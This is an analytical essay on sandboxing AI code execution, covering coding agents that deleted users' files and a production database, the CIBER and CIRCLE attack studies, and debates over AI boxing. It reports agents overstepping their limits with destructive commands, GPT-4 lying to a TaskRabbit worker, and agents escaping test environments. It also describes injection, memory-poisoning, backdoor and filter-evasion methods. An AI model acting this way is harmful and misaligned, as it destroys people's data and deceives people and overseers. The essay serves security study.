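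Sottiaux's account is the best available evidence on permission settings, since the reports on the Claude cases leave them out. It is still limited, because OpenAI makes the tool and has a reason to stress that users had switched off its protections, and Sottiaux gave neither the number of cases nor the number of people using each mode. But the conclusion seems right, because under `workspace-write` the operating system would normally block a command that tried to delete the home directory.

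Whether a sandbox would have saved Craig's project files depends on where they were. If the mirror and the live project shared one writable folder, a sandbox would have allowed every deletion. Codex's rule that keeps `.git` read-only would have saved the history if the rule covered the repository's location. Even then, Git's list had only 7,221 paths, so Git could have restored only a fraction of the 48,218 deleted files. Some of the deleted files were Git's own, so fewer than 48,218 project files were lost.

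A container with copies of the files would have worked in every case, though users would have had to copy the results back. Guillemot's finished script had to run on his real machine, but the model could have tested it in a container with made-up folders.

Restricting an agent's access to local files doesn't protect data stored elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes how Claude Code ran a "destroy" command in Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud servers according to a written plan. The command wiped the setup of two websites, including a database with two and a half years of records and the snapshots the developer had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data within about a day. Limiting the agent to one folder on the laptop wouldn't have protected the data, because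 it was on Amazon's servers. Blocking network access would have protected it, but would also have prevented the agent from doing the job.

### How CIBER tested hostile instructions

An attacker who can get instructions to the model can deliberately misuse the same access. In *CIBER*, Ba, Li and Li (2026) tested this on Open Interpreter and another open-source agent, OpenCodeInterpreter. They ran Open Interpreter with three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini) and OpenCodeInterpreter with three smaller models its developers had trained for it.

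The researchers used four types of attack:

- **Direct prompt injection** puts the harmful request in the user's own message.
- **Indirect prompt injection** puts it in the material that the agent gets back from its tools.
- **Memory poisoning** adds a fake earlier conversation in which the agent carried out a harmful request and the user praised it.
- **A prompt-based backdoor** adds a rule to the agent's standing instructions that takes effect when a certain word appears.

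Anna would face indirect injection if someone hid an instruction in her sales file. Direct injection covers both users who paste in hostile text and users who want to cause harm. The other two attacks assume that the attacker can already change the agent's history or configuration. Someone with that much access to a laptop could often do damage without the model, so the results for these two attacks matter most for services that store conversations or load instructions from elsewhere.

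The harmful tasks came from RedCode, an existing dataset of 25 scenarios, such as deleting files, reading sensitive ones, and writing code with weak encryption. With 30 test cases per scenario, four attacks, three ways of wording the request and six models, there were 54,000 tests. Another 3,000 tests used GPT-3.5-Turbo in OpenCodeInterpreter to compare the two agents on the same model.

Each agent ran in a Docker container. After each attack, a program checked whether the system had changed, for instance by comparing a file with a backup or looking for new processes, and then undid any change before the next test. An attack counted as successful if the system had changed, even if the agent had replied that it couldn't help. If the agent had gone along with the request but nothing had changed, the researchers recorded an attempt. They counted all other outcomes as rejections.

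This check is much better than grading the agent's replies, because an agent can write a refusal and run the code anyway. But Ba and colleagues don't fully explain how it works when the harmful act is reading a file, which changes nothing. The success rates also combine very different harms, from deleting a file to merely producing a program with biased logic.

### Success by form of request

The researchers worded each request as a plain instruction, as a description of code, or as code. For example, a plain instruction might ask for a script that lists the files in a folder. The description explains step by step, in ordinary English, what the program should do, and the code version supplies the finished program. The table shows the average success rate for the six models:

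| Attack | Plain instruction | Description of code | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 59.0% | 75.5% | 54.1% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 71.7% | 75.9% | 64.2% |
| Memory poisoning | 74.4% | 75.4% | 61.0% |
| Prompt-based backdoor | 17.4% | 23.3% | 14.4% |
| **Average** | **55.6%** | **62.5%** | **48.4%** |

Descriptions worked best for every type of attack. Ba and colleagues think this is because filters look for suspicious code, and a description contains none. A description also resembles an ordinary programming request, and the program the model writes from it may avoid the patterns that a filter blocks. This explanation is reasonable, but part of it is a hypothesis that the researchers didn't test separately.

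In at least one clear exception, GPT-3.5-Turbo in Open Interpreter carried out 90.0% of the attacks and hardly ever refused when the researchers put finished code directly in the user's message. A filter that looked only for code would have helped there, but much less with the other models.

The backdoor attack brings the averages down a lot. For plain instructions, the other three attacks succeeded about 68% of the time. The backdoor mostly failed against OpenCodeInterpreter's own models because they seldom followed the hidden rule, but it succeeded in 59.3% of tests with GPT-4o, which was better at following instructions. A low score can therefore mean that a model is too weak to carry out the attack.

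The agents were best at rejecting openly destructive requests, such as deleting system files, but they often carried out requests that looked like routine work, such as reading a sensitive file. In the accidents, too, the damaging code was part of an ordinary cleanup or test.

### Open Interpreter against a stricter agent

OpenCodeInterpreter runs code in a sandbox, scans it for forbidden syntax first, and filters the output. Ba and colleagues describe Open Interpreter as having no safety filter between the model and the terminal. With plain instructions, attacks succeeded in 60.2% of tests on Open Interpreter and 53.3% on OpenCodeInterpreter. However, the two averages include different models, so the comparison with GPT-3.5-Turbo in both agents is fairer:

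| Attack, as a plain instruction | Open Interpreter | OpenCodeInterpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | 87.1% | 66.9% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 69.6% | 72.4% |
| Direct prompt injection | 67.5% | 62.0% |
| Prompt-based backdoor | 28.5% | 38.0% |
| **Average** | **63.2%** | **60.0%** |

Ba and colleagues conclude that the stricter design creates a "safety floor". Their table supports this for memory poisoning, but the overall difference is only about three points, and OpenCodeInterpreter did worse against two of the four attacks. Changing the model made a bigger difference. In Open Interpreter, the average attack success rate was 69.3% with GPT-4o and 48.0% with GPT-5-mini, which rejected many more requests.

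The figures for indirect injection in OpenCodeInterpreter and Open Interpreter aren't really comparable. In OpenCodeInterpreter, the researchers replaced the model's code with harmful code just before it ran, so the model couldn't refuse and the test mainly measured the tool's filters and sandbox. In Open Interpreter, they put the attack in the results of earlier code, and the model had to read it and write the harmful code itself, so the test also measured whether the model would comply.

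The tests probably also left out Open Interpreter's main protection, a person reading each approval prompt, because that is hard to include in an automated run of tens of thousands of tests. The results are therefore closest to what a user would get with `--auto-run`. The study also came out in February, before the Rust version, whose sandbox appears to be on by default.

The rates measure whether the agents acted, not how much harm a container would have prevented. The researchers used Docker to protect their own machines, and the agents could freely damage the files inside it. CIBER counts a deleted file as a successful attack, even though a user of a hosted container like ChatGPT's would still have the original.

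The researchers recommend using a second model to judge the intent of each request, requiring a check such as human approval before outside data can become runnable code, and using digital signatures to expose faked conversation history. These measures would all make harmful code less likely to run, but none would limit what it could reach if it did.

### CIRCLE and the vendors' own containers

In *Running in CIRCLE?*, Chua (2025) tested the interpreters that OpenAI and Google host for developers. The test covered a narrower danger than CIBER did. Its 1,260 prompts asked for programs that use enough processor time, memory or disk space that they could slow down or crash a service.

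Sixty of the prompts made the request directly. The other 1,200 combined 60 heavy tasks with 20 innocent-sounding reasons for doing them, such as calibrating a test system. GPT-4.1 then read each reply, along with any code and output, and sorted it into one of six outcomes. The table combines the three least relevant ones:

| Model | Refused | Ran the task successfully | Timed out | Offered a safer task, asked a question or wrote inadequate code |
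|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6% | 16.4% | 28.3% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 4.0% | 20.3% | 53.0% | 22.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 4.8% | 19.8% | 65.1% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.0% | 40.5% | 20.9% | 37.7% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.6% | 38.2% | 14.8% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.5% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 38.9% |
| o4-mini | 7.1% | 70.2% | 12.2% | 10.5% |

All the models rarely refused. OpenAI's o4-mini refused most often and also completed the most tasks, so a model's refusal rate is a poor predictor of what it does with the requests it doesn't refuse.

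Chua sees a serious weakness here, but the prompts stayed within the normal limits of hosted interpreters, such as 1 to 2 GB of memory, and some of the tasks resemble legitimate work. One prompt asked for a million small data tables and a report of the memory they used, which a vendor that sells computing for data analysis may be happy to run. The study doesn't show that any of these programs harmed another customer or the vendor's machines.

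Chua also concludes, on mixed evidence, that disguising a request weakens the models' defences. In Chua's comparison, which appears to cover only Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model completed 25.0% of the direct requests and 16.0% of the disguised ones, though the disguised ones timed out more often (29.3% against 6.7%). Refusals were rare overall, so the models had little defence to weaken.

The timeouts are harder to interpret. Google stopped code after 30 seconds, while Chua found no documented limit for OpenAI, which probably explains much of the difference between the vendors. Chua treats a timeout as a sign of possible resource exhaustion, but it can also mean that the limit worked and stopped a program that would otherwise have run for minutes. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview refused 4.8% of the requests, and the time limit cut off many more.

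A refusal depends on the model recognising that a request is harmful, so different wording or a different model can change the result. A time limit applies equally to malicious, careless and buggy code. When pncnmnp tested ChatGPT's memory limit, the model ran the program, and the container stopped it when it used too much memory. A test that counted only refusals would have recorded this as a failure.

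A sandbox stops only what its designers chose to block. One that lets an agent organise a photo folder, for example, also lets it delete the photos, so the model's judgement and the user's backups become the main protection.

### Why the two studies can't be ranked against each other

CIRCLE and CIBER define success differently, so o4-mini's 70.2% in CIRCLE and Open Interpreter's 60.2% average in CIBER don't show that the vendor's container is the more dangerous place to run code. In CIBER, a success usually means that a program found damage or some other change in the system. In CIRCLE, it means that a language model judged that a heavy but possibly harmless task had run correctly.

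The studies also tested no models in common. CIBER's attacks included fake conversation histories and hidden rules, while every request in CIRCLE came from the user. CIRCLE left out locally installed interpreters, the only kind CIBER tested.

The two percentages would measure different things even if the models were the same, and neither reflects how much more the same code can reach on an unprotected laptop than in a vendor's container. To compare the two setups, a researcher would have to send the same attacks to the same model in both and record whether the code ran and what it reached.

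## Who was still constrained by ChatGPT's sandbox once local tools existed

CIBER and CIRCLE both test a tool that somebody has already chosen, but from 2023 users could also switch tools. Anyone annoyed by the limits of ChatGPT's container could install Open Interpreter and run code from the same model without them. Whether OpenAI's restrictions still mattered depends on whom the sandbox was protecting. Code running on a user's laptop poses no new threat to OpenAI's servers, but it may pose one to a website that the user wants to attack.

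### The case that the sandbox was already irrelevant

Even without Open Interpreter, a developer with access to OpenAI's API could write their own execution loop in a couple of dozen lines of Python.

Shortly before OpenAI announced Code Interpreter, its *GPT-4 System Card* (March 2023), a document on the model's risks, described testers connecting GPT-4 to tools outside ChatGPT's container. OpenAI had given early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. ARC combined GPT-4 with a "read-execute-print loop", which ran the model's code and returned the result, and let it delegate work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know what such a program could do on a rented cloud machine with a little money and an account for a model API. Another tester connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a molecule search, a web search, a purchase checker and a tool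 for planning chemical syntheses. GPT-4 used these to find purchasable substitutes for a leukaemia drug.

Individuals could build such programs too. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, December 2023) describes four agents that ARC's testing team, later named METR, built from language models and simple tools. The agents could run shell commands and use a browser, and the team gave them 12 tasks, from searching Wikipedia to running a phishing campaign. In *Reproducing ARC Evals’ recent report on language model agents*, one person describes repeating the tests with an agent they wrote themselves.

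The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raised the point within days of the plugin announcement, in *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box* (March 2023). He wrote that OpenAI was doing nothing its users couldn't already do, with slightly more effort, by building calls to GPT-4 into their own programs. He then asked whether plugins added any risk beyond that, and gave four ways they might:

- Plugins make such systems easier to use and easier to trust, including for people who can't program.
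- Developers have more reason to build connections when it is easy and many people will use them.
- Everyone may get into bad habits.
- OpenAI can train its models to use plugins well, which an outsider can't easily do.

Mowshowitz doubted that plugins changed much about what was technically possible but called their practical impact "huge". He was explaining why a vendor's feature can be dangerous even if determined people could have built it themselves. For the same reasons, restricting that feature can be useful even if determined people can get round the restriction. Most users take what the product offers, so if it runs code offline, their code is offline too. I see no reason why blocking something should have a smaller practical impact than offering it.

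### OpenAI and its other customers

Local tools didn't change this protection. A program on Anna's laptop runs on her own processor and kernel, so it gives her no new route to the machines where other customers' containers run. An attacker trying to reach those machines through Code Interpreter still has to start inside OpenAI's container and get past gVisor and the virtual machine beneath it. Calling GPT-4 through the API doesn't provide a route either, because the developer receives only text.

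Local tools could help an attacker prepare. gVisor is open source, so an attacker can install it at home and let an agent search it for flaws overnight. People could already search for those flaws before 2023, so the agent only saves labour, and how much it saves depends on the model. The security experts whom OpenAI hired to test GPT-4 found that it could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code was short enough, but was poor at writing exploits. Models have improved a great deal since then. Schneier (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, recalls that Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was too good at finding vulnerabilities for a general release. These improvements give OpenAI a reason to keep strengthening its container, whether or not anyone runs code locally.

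The limits on memory, time and uploads also continued to control OpenAI's costs. If Anna moves a heavy calculation to her laptop, OpenAI doesn't pay to run it.

### The user's own data

ChatGPT users' code still ran in the container, so their data was as protected as it had been before Open Interpreter. People who switched lost that protection as soon as they approved their first program, which made accidents like the 2026 deletions possible.

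Most of them gave up only their own protection, which is their right. But computers often also hold other people's data. Davidov started Claude Cowork, and it deleted his wife's photos. Anna's sales file contains her customers' names, and an office network may hold records about thousands of people who have never heard of Open Interpreter.

OpenAI's restrictions may also have pushed some users out of the sandbox and into greater risk. Someone who installed Open Interpreter only to get current exchange rates into a chart also exposed every photo and saved password in their user account. By 2026 this was less of a problem, because Codex and the Rust version of Open Interpreter had their own sandboxes.

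ChatGPT itself offered other ways to expose private data. New Atlas' *ChatGPT can now access the internet and run the code it writes*, published when plugins launched in March 2023, described a plugin from Zapier, a company that links online services, as a gateway to some 5,000 apps, including Gmail and Salesforce. A user who connected an email account through the plugin probably exposed more data than an uploaded spreadsheet would contain, and the network block on the Python container did not prevent this.

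### Outsiders whom a user might attack

Local tools most weakened the sandbox's protection against malicious users, because those users can choose which tool to run. When OpenAI announced plugins, it listed among the risks that they could make "bad actors who would defraud, mislead, or abuse others" more capable. Someone who wants to attack a website is unlikely to keep using a sandbox that can't reach it.

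Even before Open Interpreter, an attacker could ask ChatGPT for a program, copy it and run it on their own computer. Open Interpreter removed the copying and, more usefully for the attacker, returned error messages to the model so that it could try again, which matters when a program needs many corrections. Some attacks need no code at all. OpenAI's testers found that GPT-4 could draft realistic phishing emails if it had background knowledge about the target, and an attacker could send those by hand.

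Even after local tools existed, the sandbox kept attackers from using OpenAI's IP addresses and computing power. An attacker who runs the code at home has to use a personal connection, or rent or steal another one, and each option takes money or effort or leaves a trail.

OpenAI can also act against the accounts of people who misuse its hosted models, including through local tools. It reported in the system card that it had expanded its monitoring, detection and response for malicious cybersecurity requests.

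Closing an attacker's account does not stop them from using a model that runs on their own computer. Schneier says most proposed controls on AI don't affect such models, and he concludes that attempts at control are "all futile". He notes that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI has released for anyone to download, rivals the leading American models. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quoted in July 2026, believed that even a downloadable model from 2025 could break into most networks if someone built the right software around it. Neither presented a test, but both claims concern skilled attackers with time to spare, and a block in ChatGPT was probably close to useless against them.

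Schneier's word "futile" is too strong for everyone else, because a control that stops only people who don't try very hard can still stop most people.

### A formula for switching

Suppose a share *s* of the people blocked by ChatGPT's sandbox switch to a local tool, and a share *p* of those who switch then succeed. The share of blocked people who succeed anyway is *s* × *p*, so the sandbox still stops 1 − *sp* of them.

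The values in this table are invented, to show how the formula behaves:

| Type of user | Share who switch (*s*) | Share of switchers who succeed (*p*) | Attempts still prevented (1 − *sp*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user who wants one chart | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Programmer with a regular need | 40% | 80% | 68% |
| Determined attacker | 90% | 90% | 19% |

The sandbox becomes irrelevant only if both shares, *p* and *s*, are close to 100%. The irrelevance argument shows that *p* can be high for people with some skill, but it shows nothing about *s*, which depends on whether people have heard of the alternative and can install it, and on how much they want the result.

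Whether the sandbox appears to work can depend on whether one counts attempts or damage. Suppose that 95 of every 100 blocked attempts come from casual users and five from determined attackers. With the values in the table, about one casual attempt and four attacks get through, so the sandbox prevents 95% of attempts. But if each attack does a hundred times as much damage as a casual user's mistake, the sandbox prevents only about 32% of the damage.

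Many of the blocked attempts are also harmless. For a user who wanted to chart Apple's share price, a blocked attempt is a product failure. The 99% that makes the sandbox look effective against casual misuse includes the legitimate work it stopped.

The formula overstates the sandbox's benefit because it assumes that every attempt would have succeeded without it. If only a share *b* would have succeeded, the sandbox prevents 1 − *sp*/*b* of the successes. In the table, 81% of the determined attackers' attempts succeed locally. If ChatGPT without its network block would have completed only 75% of them, because its model refused the rest or ran out of time, then the block slightly increases the number of successful attempts by sending attackers to a tool with fewer limits. This can happen only if the local tool works better for the attacker than ChatGPT would have, which is plausible for someone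 using a local model with little safety training.

The values of *s* and *p* also change over time. In March 2023, users who wanted to switch had to write the loop themselves. By September they could install Open Interpreter and buy an API key, and by 2026 OpenAI was distributing its own local agent, Codex. If these changes raised the casual user's *s* to 20% and *p* to 90%, the share prevented would fall from 99% to 82%. But Codex runs in a sandbox by default, so for containment, only people who turn that sandbox off or choose a tool without one should count as switchers.

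### Why the popularity figures don't give the share who switched

One way to estimate *s* is to compare how many people use each tool. Open Interpreter had 63,970 GitHub stars on 15 June 2026, according to GitPedia. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in 2023 and about 1.2 billion in September 2026. The 2026 figures give roughly one star for every 19,000 weekly users, which would suggest that almost nobody switched.

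But starring a project on GitHub only bookmarks it. The total includes people who starred the program in 2023 and never installed it, and misses people who installed it without a GitHub account. It has built up over three years and includes people who bookmarked the old Python program, which differs greatly from the Rust version now under the same name. It also leaves out everyone who used another local tool or wrote their own.

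The ChatGPT figures are no better for this purpose, because they include everyone who used the service in a given week, and most conversations probably don't involve running code. When OpenAI opened Code Interpreter to paying subscribers in July 2023, Latent Space estimated that there were about two million of them. Subscribers had to switch the feature on, so two million is an upper limit on its users at the time, and the true number may have been much lower. That limit is about a fiftieth of the 100 million weekly users.

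The formula requires the number of people the sandbox stopped and how many of them then ran the job somewhere else. Both figures are broader than that. OpenAI could count the first group from failed programs in its containers, but it wouldn't normally know what those users did next. A survey of people who had hit a limit would be better evidence about *s* than any count of stars.

### Everyone else, from a model acting against instructions

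In its plugin announcement, OpenAI also mentioned "mistaken or misaligned actions taken by the model". A misaligned action here is one where the model pursues something its users and developers don't want. Users can cause this kind of harm unintentionally, so stopping attackers isn't enough to prevent it, and the victims may include people with no connection to the user.

For ordinary mistakes, each sandboxed session is one fewer that can do damage outside the sandbox, and the formula applies as before, but the calculation changes if a single failure could be disastrous. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each session outside a sandbox has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an irreversible disaster, and that the sessions are independent. With a million such sessions, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. If sandboxes covered 90% of them and always held, the chance would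 fall to about 10%. With ten million sessions, the same coverage would only reduce it from almost 100% to 63%. Sandboxing most sessions therefore reduces the risk a lot while the total is small, but much less once unsandboxed agents are very common.

In 2023 the chance that GPT-4 would copy itself, acquire resources or avoid being shut down in any one session looked very low. ARC tested it for these abilities and found it "ineffective" at all three. However, the testers hadn't trained the model for these tasks, and they had only earlier versions, which were weaker in some relevant respects than the released model. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would need further experiments on the final model.

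One of ARC's exercises also shows how little a code sandbox covers. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4, which had been told to reason aloud, decided to make up an excuse. It claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A container that restricts Python programs would not have prevented this, because the model only had to lie in writing.

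Kinniment and colleagues warned that once a system can replicate and adapt on its own, limiting its abilities may become much harder. Local tools matter more in that situation because the vendor can't simply switch off a copy running on other people's computers with a downloaded model.

### Two readings for AI boxing

People who worried about powerful AI had argued for years over whether isolation could contain it, and they drew conflicting lessons from what OpenAI did.

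One reading is that AI companies abandoned isolation as soon as it became inconvenient. On 24 March 2023, the day after the plugin announcement, the AI safety researcher davidad (2023) contrasted OpenAI's network block with its Zapier partnership, which let the model carry out more than 50,000 actions across 5,000 apps. New Atlas made a similar point more cheerfully, writing that ChatGPT was starting "to reach outside the cage it's kept in".

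OpenAI had a partial answer, since an action such as "send this email" through Zapier is more predictable than an arbitrary program with an open connection, and a company can review a list of actions in advance. But someone replying to davidad suggested that some Zapier actions might come close to running code, and gave a 40% chance that someone would rig up such access within a couple of weeks. Mowshowitz reported that users could reach more than 80 unannounced plugins by removing one parameter from a request, because only checks on the user's side hid them. OpenAI doesn't seem to have treated each new connection as a serious breach of containment.

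In 2023, a commenter on the forum LessWrong predicted that OpenAI would not keep Code Interpreter closed in a virtual machine forever. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, code in ordinary ChatGPT still couldn't contact websites in August 2026, more than three years later. In ChatGPT Work, however, code apparently has an open internet connection, as the commenter predicted.

People who wanted caution may be partly to blame for the lack of sandboxing. One commenter under Mowshowitz's post argued that safety advocates had spent years explaining why a sandbox wouldn't hold a superintelligent AI, and that technologists had concluded they didn't need one. Another recalled proposing to train an AI on data that contained nothing about humans or computers and study it in a sandbox. Worried researchers had replied that this would delay the problem only briefly. A third doubted that such an AI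 could make anything useful, and thought it might deduce the missing facts anyway. The dispute is partly about whether a sandbox has to work forever to be worth building. If it only has to work on the models of the next few years, the early arguments against it are much weaker.

The other reading is that companies released models without isolation and the feared result did not follow. In *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All*, an essay on a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, Pueyo asks whether people should be more scared or feel "safer knowing that we are still alive". In a 2023 reply to davidad, one writer argued that the model had no goals, so connecting it to real-world controls was dangerous only in the way that a self-driving car is. Another writer countered that a model without goals of its own can still simulate characters that have them.

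Survival is weak evidence that the worst fears were unlikely, because nobody would be around to ask Pueyo's question if they had come true. The lack of harm so far may also reflect the models' limited abilities. ARC tested GPT-4 and found it incapable of replicating, which suggests that releasing it was fairly safe with or without a sandbox, but the result is no guide to the safety of a model that can replicate.

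According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company's agents left their test environments in July 2026 and entered other organisations' systems. This is stronger evidence against the reassuring reading than anything that happened with Code Interpreter, although the agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products.
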